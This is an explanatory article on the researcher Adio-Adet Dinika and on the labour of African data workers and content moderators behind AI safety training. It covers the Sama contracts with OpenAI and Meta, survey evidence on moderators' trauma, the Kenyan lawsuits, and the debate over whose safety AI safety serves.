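# Adio-Adet Dinika on AI safety and present-day harms to data workers

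## Who is Adio-Adet Dinika, and what has he argued about AI and its workers?

Adio-Adet Dinika is a political scientist who studies the workers who label training data for artificial intelligence, screen violent and abusive material, and rate AI systems' answers. He works at the University of Bremen in Germany and at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. In a September 2024 essay, he argued that talk of ever more capable machines hides these workers and the harm their jobs do to them. His work bears on a wider debate over which of AI's harms deserve attention first.

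Data workers label data, moderate content or rate AI outputs, usually through a contractor or an online platform. Content moderators review posts, images or model outputs and remove those that break a company's rules. In *Data Workers, In Their Own Voices*, Rand and Hendrix (2024) trace data work back to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where Rand once tried tasks like clicking on every picture of a motorcycle, for a few cents per task. Demand has since grown with social media and AI, and the tasks have become more gruelling.

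AI safety is research and policy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Alignment is the narrower task of making a system pursue the goals and values that its developers or users intend. Some people in the safety field worry mainly about existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. AI ethics deals with justice and the social effects of AI, such as bias, surveillance, labour conditions and concentrated power. These fields overlap. For example, someone in Nairobi who labels abusive text so that a chatbot will not reproduce it does work that AI safety depends on and that AI ethicists study.

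### From gig work to AI work

Dinika came to AI through research on the gig economy. He took a master's degree in public administration at the University of Zimbabwe and then a doctorate in Bremen, with a thesis titled *Digital Labour Mirage*. According to the abstract on his graduate school's page, BIGSSS's *Adio-Adet Tichafara Dinika, Ph.D*, he examined whether the facts justify the widespread optimism about digital work in sub-Saharan Africa. He chose Zimbabwe for its economic troubles, South Africa for its more developed digital sector, and Rwanda as an emerging hub. In one of the thesis's three papers, he considers whether digital work can relieve unemployment, inequality and poverty. In another, he uses Rwanda as a case study to examine whether young people have the skills for it. In the last, he analyses the insecurity of platform work using the ideas of Marx and of Kwame Nkrumah,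 Ghana's first president and a critic of neo-colonialism.

Despite that gloomy title, he was fairly hopeful at first. In September 2023, while still an intern at DAIR, he told African Business that AI would certainly destroy jobs, but that Africa's young population gave it an opportunity if governments trained people quickly, as he thought Rwanda was doing. He also warned that without labour protections, AI adoption could lead to the exploitation of African workers, because digital jobs had already created a large reserve of people for employers to draw on. A year later that risk had become his main subject, and fieldwork in Kenya seems to have been the reason. At a launch event in July 2024, which Rand and Hendrix recorded, he said that everything he had understood before the fieldwork was "a drop in the ocean".

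At the University of Bremen, Dinika works in ZeMKI, the centre for media and communication research, on a Volkswagen Foundation-funded project about African AI governance and digital sovereignty. He also held a 2025–2026 policy fellowship at Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

### DAIR and the Data Workers' Inquiry

Gebru announced DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after she left Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. She had co-written a paper on the risks of rushing to build large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. According to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025), the paper met resistance inside Google, and the company fired her after she complained of being silenced. More than 1,200 colleagues protested.

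Gebru wanted a place where researchers could set their own agenda, away from the influence of large technology companies. AI "needs to be brought back down to earth", she said in DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021), because people had come to see it as superhuman, inevitable and beyond their control. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations funded the launch. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021) put the initial budget at $3.7 million, and the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists a further $800,000 in 2025. Foundations have agendas too, but none of these four sells AI. Gebru still regards the source of money as the central problem in her field. Asked in June 2026 what American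 science should change, she told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that research incentives had to be separated from corporations and the military.

DAIR says AI can benefit people when it is made carefully and inclusively, and should be blocked when it does more harm than good, so it is not an anti-AI organisation. One of Dinika's colleagues there is building a translation system for Tigrinya and Amharic, languages of Ethiopia that the big companies serve poorly. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview after she won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, Gebru says claims about existential risk are overblown. Dinika's argument about labour does not include or depend on that view.

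In a 2024 podcast episode, Heavybit's *Ep. #11, Ghost Workers with Adio Dinika of DAIR Institute*, Dinika explained what drew him to DAIR. The technology industry struck him as extremely male and extremely white, and he wanted somewhere he could do proper science and also push for change. He said, "I am a researcher, but I'm also an activist," which is relevant when weighing his evidence.

His main project at DAIR is the Data Workers' Inquiry, which he co-leads, according to the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Adio-Adet Dinika* profile. DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the Technical University of Berlin launched it in July 2024, and it now spans nine countries. The project aims to have data workers investigate their own workplaces, choose the questions and publish in whatever form suits them, so far including reports, zines, comics, podcasts and films. On the Heavybit podcast,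 Dinika contrasted it with "helicopter" research, in which academics fly to Kenya, ask questions, fly home and build careers on the answers. He wanted the workers to have an equal say in both the agenda and the storytelling. Taking part is risky because some participants still worked for the companies they were describing, and non-disclosure agreements bind many of them.

### The argument of the 2024 essay

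Dinika's fullest statement of his argument is *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future*, published in the magazine Noema on 25 September 2024. It opens with a social media user scrolling without a thought past a blurred picture labelled "sensitive content". Dinika writes that technology companies credit software with keeping such material away from the public, which he calls "a comforting lie". Automated filters miss sarcasm, cultural context and the subtler kinds of hate speech. They do worse in languages with little training data, so companies hire people who speak those languages to review the material instead.

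He also gives examples from outside moderation. One is Amazon's checkout-free shops, which the news site The Information had reported relied on about 1,000 workers, mostly in India, to track what customers took. Amazon agreed that workers watched videos to validate purchases, but denied the number and that anyone monitored shoppers live. He adds that Facebook's M assistant relied more on people than on software. He concludes that a person makes the final call behind "almost every AI decision". Moderation and a couple of products are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The examples make it plausible that companies oversell automation, but they don't show how often it happens.

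Dinika then argues that the industry excuses the trauma of today's moderators by pointing to future systems that will need no moderators. Yet building those systems, he says, takes more human labour, which exposes more people to the same kind of material. He quotes no executive who reasons this way, so this seems to be his interpretation of how the industry justifies itself. He is right that the systems require human labour, since filters learn to recognise abuse from examples that people have labelled. But a filter that works can also spare later workers from seeing such material. Whether total exposure rises or falls depends on how much labelling the filter needs and how much reviewing it replaces, and the essay has no figures for either.

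He also says that AI development "often diverts resources and attention" from the people doing the work, with companies putting billions into machine learning while neglecting their moderators' basic mental health needs. The contrast is damning, but it doesn't show diversion. Showing that would take evidence such as a budget, or a company that cut its counselling to pay for its models. A firm with billions to spend could presumably afford both, which makes the neglect harder to excuse, but neglect is a different charge from diversion. Dinika's claim here is about AI development in general, and he does not say that research on safety or existential risk takes anything from workers.

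His broadest claim is that exploitation is "a systemic feature of the industry". He bases this on interviews with more than 20 workers in Kenya and on accounts the Inquiry gathered from others in Syria, Lebanon, Germany, Colombia, Venezuela and Brazil. The three people portrayed in full all worked in Nairobi for Sama, a San Francisco company that moderated content for Meta, the owner of Facebook. One of them, Abrha, fled the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2021. Sama needed speakers of Tigrinya and Amharic and had him review posts from the same war, and in those posts he came across his cousin's body.

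The essay describes a common pattern behind such stories. Employers recruit people who cannot easily refuse, such as refugees and migrants whose visas depend on the job. They set quotas of hundreds of items an hour, watch workers' screens and even their faces, and use non-disclosure agreements to keep complaints private. Richard Mathenge, a former team lead who helped found a moderators' union, believes he lost his job because of it. Meta told Dinika that it requires contractors to provide on-site support around the clock and access to private healthcare from the first day. Sama's chief executive has expressed regret over taking the contract.

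Twenty-odd interviews with people willing to talk cannot show what share of data workers suffer in this way, and the most detailed evidence concerns a single contractor. But fear of dismissal and lawsuits keeps people quiet, so the absence of other accounts proves little. Similar complaints from several countries and companies make it hard to blame everything on one bad employer in Nairobi. "Systemic" seems a fair description of the pressures on workers, but different evidence is needed to establish how common the worst harm is.

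The essay's estimate of the technology is out of date. In September 2024 Dinika wrote that AI was "nowhere near capable" of understanding the nuances of human communication. He had earlier said on the Heavybit podcast that automation might displace these workers "at some point", but insisted that it was not happening yet. Models have improved enormously since, so those statements are not a reliable description of AI in late 2026. This progress weakens his claim that people make nearly every final decision. It does much less to weaken his claim that people's work goes into the systems, which was also the theme of his February 2025 appearance on the University of St. Gallen's podcast *Machines That Fail Us #7* (2025). That work also continues. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, reports that Posada, a Yale scholar, finds gig-style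 terms spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

### What he would change

Dinika proposes three reforms, and the most conventional is better mental health care. Companies would have to provide regular, mandatory counselling with therapists trained specifically in the trauma of data work. He wants it offered in workers' own languages, with crisis support at any hour, and continued after the job ends. He says existing "wellness programs" tend to offer occasional group sessions or a general counsellor, and often stop when the contract ends.

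He also wants a "trauma cap", modeled on radiation limits for nuclear workers. Employers would limit how much disturbing material a person sees in a given period, rotate people between harsher and milder queues, and grant annual trauma leave. A video of extreme violence would count for more than a spam post. In effect, each worker would have a running total of items weighted by severity, and would stop when it reached the cap.

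The analogy is attractive, but radiation dose has a unit and a badge can measure it, while no such unit exists for exposure to a video of a killing. The same video may affect Abrha, who might know the street, quite differently from the colleague beside him. Rotation also spreads the material among more people without reducing it. That helps if harm rises steeply with repeated exposure, but much less if a single terrible image can do lasting damage. The essay does not say which is closer to the truth, though a cap could still be worth having as a crude limit.

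He calls for an independent body to enforce such standards, with powers to inspect without notice, audit and impose penalties, and a safe channel for complaints. Former data workers would sit on it alongside ethicists, mental health professionals and human rights experts. Self-regulation, he writes, is like trusting a jackal with the chicken coop. He doesn't say which government would give this body its powers, an awkward gap when the client, the contractor and the worker may be in different countries. Courts have begun to deal with the same problem. Five days before the essay appeared, a Kenyan court ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya over Sama's dismissal of dozens of moderators.

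On the Heavybit podcast, he had argued more broadly for regulation, comparing it to having a highway code before letting people drive. Some workers he had come across had two-week contracts and didn't know whether another would follow, so he wanted clear rules on contract length and pay. He also wanted workers to be able to see and delete the data that platforms collect on them, and to have a right to contest decisions made by software. A driver for the ride-hailing company Bolt in Kenya had told him that refusing too many distant pickups led to a ban, with no appeal, because "it's the algorithm".

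The hardest objection he addressed there concerns wages. Companies that hire refugees for data work say they pay above the local average, so the workers are better off. Dinika accepts that the pay is higher but rejects the conclusion. He says paying $3 an hour where others get $2 is no favour when the minimum wage in the United States or Germany is $12. (The figure roughly fits Germany in 2024; the American federal minimum was $7.25.) He grants that pay differs between countries, and he names no wage that would be fair. The dispute depends on whether one compares the work with the job the worker would otherwise have or the wage with what the client would pay at home. Dinika relies mainly on the second comparison. By August 2026 he was asking for authority over AI as well as fair pay, according to the summary of a later interview in the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Adio-Adet Dinika,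 Ph.D, on "The African Innovators Series"* (2026).

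## How does making AI safe depend on data workers, and what does it cost them?

Chatbot developers rely on people's judgement in at least two parts of safety training. Workers label abusive text so that a filter can learn to catch similar text. Raters also compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train it to give answers like the ones raters prefer. Spending a nine-hour shift labelling descriptions of child abuse carries risks that choosing the clearer of two answers about tax does not.

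### How the labels and ratings work

To build a filter, workers read thousands of passages and label each one as, say, hate speech, sexual abuse, violence or none of these. Developers adjust the filter until its output matches the labels, then test it on new passages. They can use the finished filter to block a chatbot's bad answers before a user reads them, or to remove the worst text from the training data for future models.

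Human feedback training (RLHF) relies on comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score answers consistently out of ten. Suppose a user asks how many paracetamol tablets are safe for a bad headache. A rater picks an answer with the limit on the packet and a warning about liver damage over one with advice to keep taking tablets until the pain stops.

A second model, the reward model, gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

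$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose the reward model first gives A 0.2 and B 1.2. The gap is −1, so the formula puts the chance of a rater choosing A at 27%. Since the rater chose A, training pushes A's score up and B's down. If the scores end at 1.6 and 0.1, the gap is 1.5 and the chance is 82%. A single rating moves the scores only slightly, so developers collect many thousands. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

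The reward model learns from raters' choices, which aren't always correct or safe. If raters hurry, can't check a claim or follow bad instructions, their mistakes end up in its scores. That gives developers a selfish reason to care about working conditions.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

The best-known case of safety labelling comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four workers. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, tended to produce violent, sexist and racist remarks because OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Nobody could clean that much text by hand, so OpenAI decided to build a filter.

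From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, the contractor that also moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi. The work came under three contracts, for hate speech, violence and sexual abuse, with a total value of about $200,000. Sama put roughly 36 people on it, with a separate team for each subject. Some passages described child abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. The workers labelled text for a filter, and Perrigo does not report that they ranked the chatbot's answers.

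Sama disputed much of what the workers said about the job:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two of the four workers said they could only have group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama managed pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. The accounts of counselling may conflict less than they seem to, since workers can have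 a right to see a therapist but a quota that leaves no time for it. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, but they were about a ninth of the workforce, and the other workers may have fared better or worse.

The arrangement broke down in February 2022, and Sama cancelled all its OpenAI work eight months early. Sama had begun a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said the instructions that mentioned illegal categories arrived only after work had begun. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Workers told Perrigo that managers gave them a different reason for the cancellation, which was TIME's exposé of Sama's Facebook moderation, also published in February.

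Most of the labellers moved to other tasks and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for labelling explicit content, while others lost their jobs. One said staff had told managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". Because the income wasn't replaced, ending the harmful work also hurt the workers financially.

### The work in 2026

Developers now have other sources of feedback. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer by verifying a proof or running tests. For questions of tone or harm, a model can compare two answers against written principles and choose between them in place of a human rater. Anthropic described a version of this method, which it called constitutional AI, in 2022. People still write the principles and check the results, and companies also want specialist raters, including the doctors and lawyers Posada describes. These methods should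 reduce the amount of abusive text that people have to read, but it is hard to know by how much because companies say so little about their suppliers. In 2023, OpenAI would not name the outsourcing firms it used.

Kenyan workers were still training AI for large American companies this spring. According to an April 2026 BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Sama's staff labelled video from Meta's smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret images. They also read transcripts of users' conversations with the assistant and checked whether it had answered adequately, work very similar to the rating described above. In February, some of them told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched footage of users having sex or going to the toilet. Fortune (2026) reports that workers also saw sensitive financial documents, and that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI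 training.

Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract. Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people on 16 April, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most of them had worked on the Meta project. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, and that people review such material only with users' clear consent. Sama replied that Meta had never notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement told the BBC that the standards were "standards of secrecy". The timing fits his explanation, and also the similar one that Meta was trying to contain a privacy scandal.

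### How the work affects people

In *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, including Dinika, surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta or TikTok content, and interviewed 15 of them. Their main measure, the CORE-10, has ten questions about distress in the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. The moderators averaged 21.9, and 55% fell into the two most serious categories, which begin at about 20. A separate survey of 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas had found an average of 10.7.

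That gap is enormous, but the two surveys reached different kinds of people. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' online groups, with help from members, and 62% of their respondents had left the work. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out in *I've Seen Enough* that the other survey recruited from a technology company's pool of moderators. People who stay in a moderators' group after leaving the work may be unusually unwell, while people who answer a survey sent through their employer may be unusually well, or unusually careful in their answers. Current TikTok moderators in the African sample averaged 17.2. Using only their scores narrows the gap by about two-fifths, but it remains large.

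The paper also overstates one result. It reports that 47% of TikTok moderators were in the two most serious categories, but by its own counts that figure applies only to former TikTok moderators. Including current ones, the share is 30 out of 78, or 38%.

Former moderators scored worse than current ones, which Abdelkadir and colleagues take as evidence of lasting trauma. They may be right, but the most distressed people may also be the most likely to leave, and a one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Unemployment also seems to matter, because former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

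According to the interviews, recruiters had advertised some jobs as "customer service" or "translation", and employers let migrants' work permits lapse, which left the migrants afraid of the police and unable to visit home. All 15 interviewees found the company's counselling unhelpful, and they complained that what they told counsellors reached their managers. One worked out that two therapists could see about 42 people a day, on a shift of more than 200.

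This complicates Dinika's proposal for mandatory counselling. If workers think the counsellor reports to the boss, compulsory sessions could make matters worse. The interviewees wanted therapists from outside the company. They also wanted more automation. One former Meta moderator said some material "should not be handled by human beings at all". But the interviewees doubted that AI could take over the whole job.

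Unlike most research on moderators, the study by Gauthier and colleagues has a comparison group. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support staff of similar age, income and hours. Trained interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as far more severe, by about one and a half standard deviations. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. Yet only one of the 19 met the criteria for PTSD in the interview, although five had passed the threshold on a questionnaire. Questionnaire scores, including those from the CORE-10, are signs of distress, not diagnoses. The comparison group did worse on one measure, hazardous drinking. With so few people, a few different answers could change any of these results.

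Most of the Seattle moderators earned over $90,000 a year, so good pay does not seem to prevent the harm. The comparison group labelled data or helped customers without expecting to see anything disturbing, and they were in better health on most measures. This suggests that the harm comes far more from disturbing material than from labelling itself. The moderation research is therefore relevant to jobs like the one Sama did for OpenAI, but much less relevant to raters who compare ordinary answers.

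The same researchers surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, recruited through contractors linked to a major technology company. About a quarter scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, and nearly half scored above the threshold for depression. So distress is common even in a sample that campaigners did not help recruit. There are fewer studies of AI labellers. Chukunzira interviewed both labellers and moderators in Nairobi for *Digital chains, mental strains*, and lists graphic content among the recurring sources of strain.

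### What the contracts say

Interviews depend on memory, and companies can dispute them. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used European data protection law to get the employers' own documents. The law lets people demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them, and it can cover workers outside Europe if the company operates in Europe. Five former workers, three from the French outsourcing firm Teleperformance and two from Sama, demanded their files. Both companies at first insisted that only Kenyan law applied. After months of letters, four of the five had received a contract or appointment letter, and two had received their non-disclosure agreements.

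The workers' employment documents support several of the complaints from the interviews. Teleperformance had hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer service representative". Sama's description of another worker's duties did not use the words "content moderation" or warn of traumatic material. Sama renewed one contract for only a week. Both firms tied bonuses of up to 20% of salary to targets that the contracts did not specify. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, a Kenyan moderator said that an automated system flagged ambiguous posts about a war, and that reviewers lost some of their bonuses because the posts were hard to judge quickly. Sama's non-disclosure agreements last for five years after a worker leaves, and define confidential information so broadly that they seem to cover a worker's own hours and duties.

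Tighanimine and colleagues acknowledge that five people can't represent an industry, but a contract is good evidence of its own terms. Outside pressure has improved conditions at Sama, at least for a while. Fairwork, a research project that grades employers, at first found that Sama met none of its standards. Sama then changed 24 policies and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the next assessment.

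In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) identified 17 data-work firms and traced the industry across 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Their staff numbers need caution, since they credit one firm, Africashore, with over three million employees. They also surveyed 81 workers through the African Content Moderators Union. Of the 62 who gave their actual hours, 61% worked more than eight a day. Low pay, emotional stress and fear of reprisals each troubled over 80% of those who answered a question about problems at work. Most respondents had worked for Sama, 83% were unemployed and only three had worked solely as labellers, so the survey mainly covers Sama's former moderators.

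Kauna Malgwi, a clinical psychologist who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, co-wrote all three of these African studies and helps lead the union. She also wrote Malgwi (2025), *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers*, for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Outsiders would have struggled to reach these workers, and her involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, but agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

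The Inquiry deliberately involves workers in its research. Milagros Miceli, Dinika and colleagues defend this approach in a 2025 paper on workers' "epistemic authority", the idea that people who do a job have expert knowledge of it and should help to direct research about it. Dinika and other researchers edit the workers' reports. One of these, Gebrekidan's *Content Moderation* (2024), describes drug use and self-harm among Meta's moderators in Nairobi, which an outside researcher might never hear about. The method is good at finding problems and explaining how they arise, but it can't measure how common they are because it uses no random sample or comparison group.

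### Is the pay good by local standards?

According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended its wages by saying that much higher ones would "distort local labor markets". Dinika's answer is that paying more than a low local wage is no favour when the client would pay far more at home. The OpenAI contract gives this answer some support, because OpenAI was already paying $12.50 an hour and most of it never reached the person reading the text.

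It isn't clear that the pay beat local wages. Sama's labellers were taking home as little as $1.32 an hour when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, though the $1.52 is presumably before tax. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 47 of the 58 people who answered the question on pay earned $500 a month or less, while average Kenyan earnings were $590. But many young graduates can't get a job that pays the average. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Silent Toll of AI Safety* counts moderation among the few well-paid office jobs open to them in many African cities, and calls it a "golden handcuff" that keeps people in work that is making them ill.

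Janah's argument seems weak for this kind of work. A few dozen better-paid labellers would hardly have upset the Nairobi labour market, and dangerous jobs normally pay extra. The companies have a stronger argument when they say that people choose these jobs and are sorry to lose them, as the OpenAI labellers were. But that holds only if applicants know what the work involves, which they can't learn from an advertisement for "customer service".

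### The lawsuits in Kenya

Misleading job advertisements are also at issue in court. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in 2022. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, the suit claims that the companies lured applicants with ads that gave no warning of the work, which amounted to forced labour, and brought people from other countries under false pretences, which amounted to human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Meta asked the court to remove it from the case and says it requires contractors to provide industry-leading pay and support.

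Moderators who lost their jobs at Sama brought a second case in 2023, and the September 2024 appeal ruling allowed them to pursue Meta as well as its contractor. That December, The Guardian reported that doctors had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya. The diagnoses are stronger evidence of injury than a questionnaire, but the people diagnosed were involved in a legal dispute, and the figure can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general. At the end of April 2026, the BBC described the moderators' legal action as ongoing.

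After the Kenyan lawsuits began, Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found even worse conditions. Winning the lawsuits could bring former moderators compensation, but it would not directly protect the people now doing the work in Ghana.

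## What do Dinika and his DAIR colleagues object to in AI safety talk?

Dinika and his colleagues often start from a contrast in which one group of people gets the safety and another takes the risk. When Meta moved its African content moderation from Kenya to Ghana, for example, Facebook's users presumably noticed nothing. They also ask who should decide how an AI system behaves, and who should answer for the harm it does. Dinika has made a version of each of these objections himself, though he directs them at AI companies and not at research on existential risk. Gebru goes further, with an argument that isn't Dinika's. She and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that much of the AI safety field descends from an ideology with roots in eugenics.

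### Safe for whom?

Botlhokwa Ranta left her child in South Africa to moderate posts for Sama in Nairobi. "We were the janitors of the internet," she told Dinika. She reviewed sexual abuse, racism and domestic violence, much of it from her own country. When her sister died, she said, her boss gave her a few days off but refused to move her to a milder queue that had an opening.

Dinika compares people who scroll through clean feeds to people who eat eggs without seeing how the hens live. Users' comfort depends on workers' exposure to horrible material. Companies keep that exposure out of sight, so nobody feels much pressure to reduce it. Kauna Malgwi, a former moderator and union leader who has co-written research with Dinika, applies the same idea to the word "safety" in her own essay for the Platform Cooperativism Consortium. If AI safety rests on the psychological destruction of workers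 in poorer countries, she writes, "then that AI is not 'safe'; it is exploitative."

Malgwi may be mixing two meanings of the word. A chatbot's filter can work well even if labelling its examples made people ill, just as a car can deserve a good crash-test rating even if the factory that built it maims people. But her point doesn't depend on the word. Anyone who works on AI safety in order to protect people has a reason to care about the labellers too, including those who never use the product.

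A tougher reply is that a few dozen labellers suffered so that millions of users would see less abuse. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, observe that research on out-of-control AI mainly expresses utilitarian values, while AI ethics gives priority to the people who carry the heaviest burdens. The two camps hardly need to disagree about Sama's labellers, though, because a utilitarian who counts the workers at all should also want them treated better when it would cost OpenAI so little. Its contracts with Sama came to only about $200,000, so it could probably have tripled the workers' take-home pay, halved their quotas and hired outside therapists for well under a million dollars, a small sum compared with the cost of training a leading model.

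Malgwi also appeals to the companies' self-interest. She writes that traumatised moderators let more hate speech through and take down legitimate political posts. But a company can also keep accuracy up by replacing moderators as they burn out.

A related complaint is about which harms the safety agenda includes. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities that would oblige them to add protections or hold a model back. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) point out that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Neither woman lists DAIR as her affiliation, but they draw on Gebru's work.

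According to AlgorithmWatch, the reasoning behind such priorities is that a real possibility of extinction dwarfs every other problem. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't follow that the other issues can wait, because a moderator with PTSD has it now, however AI turns out.

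Silva also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva's definitions produce part of the gap between safety and ethics papers, because each paper could go into only one class and she defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, including "the unjust distribution of burdens". A paper on moderators' trauma would probably count as ethics even if a safety researcher wrote it.

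Her finding that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements supports the objection more strongly, because a researcher who tests models with software may never come across the people who labelled the data.

Defenders of the frameworks can fairly say that a plan for preventing biological attacks needn't also set labour standards. That defence works if other rules protect the workers, and Sama's former moderators have spent years in court trying to establish whether any do.

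### Who writes the rules?

Dinika made his most recent objection in "The Labor AI Refuses to Name", an interview Rebecca Mbaya published in August 2026. According to the Digital Constitutionalism Network's summary, he argues that fair pay and protection from harm aren't enough, and that it also matters whether the people whose judgement helps produce machine intelligence have any authority over what it becomes. He wants them more involved in design and regulation.

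The argument depends on three premises. First, rating a chatbot's answers takes judgement, and training on human feedback builds that judgement into the model. Second, people whose judgement shapes a system deserve some say in how it behaves. Third, raters currently have almost no say, because the developer writes the instructions and the contractor enforces them.

The work clearly takes judgement. Abrha, the Tigrayan refugee in Dinika's essay, agonised over whether to mark retaliatory posts by his own people as hate speech. He probably understood those posts better than whoever wrote the policy, but he also belonged to one side of the war, which is a good reason not to let him write the policy alone.

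It is also fairly clear that raters lack influence. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), by researchers who ran annotation workshops, describes an industry that separates the "high-value" work of defining categories from the "low-skill" work of applying them. The people who do these two kinds of work often live in different countries, and annotators have no channel for sending corrections back. In the workshops, which covered uses of AI in activism and journalism, participants learned from one another and drew on their own expertise. So people don't need a doctorate in computer science to discuss how to classify data, though a workshop can't show whether their rules would make a better chatbot.

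Dinika shares this respect for workers' expertise with Milagros Miceli and his other co-authors from the Data Workers' Inquiry. But it is much easier to share control of a research project than of a commercial product.

The weakest premise is that contributors deserve a say. Bricklayers who build a hospital don't get a vote on its admissions policy. Chatbot users, and people who don't use chatbots but are affected by them, may have at least as good a claim as raters. Raters also disagree with one another, so someone has to set a common standard.

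Still, "alignment" can hide the same difficulty. Bristow and colleagues note that the word leaves unclear whether a system should follow individual or collective preferences, and how to combine them. If nobody answers those questions in public, the company answers them by default. Dinika only has to show that raters belong among the people who help decide, not that they should run AI.

Some developers have a partial answer, because they publish the written principles they use to train their models. Anyone can read and criticise these, including a rater in Nairobi, so they are far more open than a confidential labelling manual. But the company still writes them and decides which criticisms to accept. Wider participation is possible. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an experimental model, though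 they wanted a sample of the American public, not of the workers who help train models. And as written principles replace individual ratings, raters lose what little influence they had to the people who write the principles.

Raters' weakness also has an economic cause, which Dinika explains in the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025). He says some workers have set up cooperatives to label data and find their own clients, but these fail because their pool of workers is too small. The big platforms have a surplus of workers. One of them, Mindrift, advertised over 5,770 openings in four months under only 238 titles, without promising anyone work. Its online community had reached 10,000 members by July 2025. Dinika also recalls an employer telling someone to "be grateful you have a job", on the grounds that it hired "the unemployable". His comments there are about labour, and the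 investigation does not quote him on AI safety or existential risk.

A rater whom the company can replace by tomorrow can't safely argue with the labelling guide, so a formal right to comment would mean little without some protection from dismissal. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the same reporters that she wants "representation in decision-making" along with clear contracts and a way to bring grievances. Malgwi has helped found a workers' cooperative, which would give its members more control, but she admits that clients tend to choose the cheapest supplier.

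### Who takes the blame?

Dinika thinks companies' boasts about automated moderation also help them escape responsibility. "How can you blame an algorithm?" he asks in the Noema essay. When he told the story of the Bolt driver on the Heavybit podcast, he agreed with the host's remark that the algorithm gave managers "a layer of deniability".

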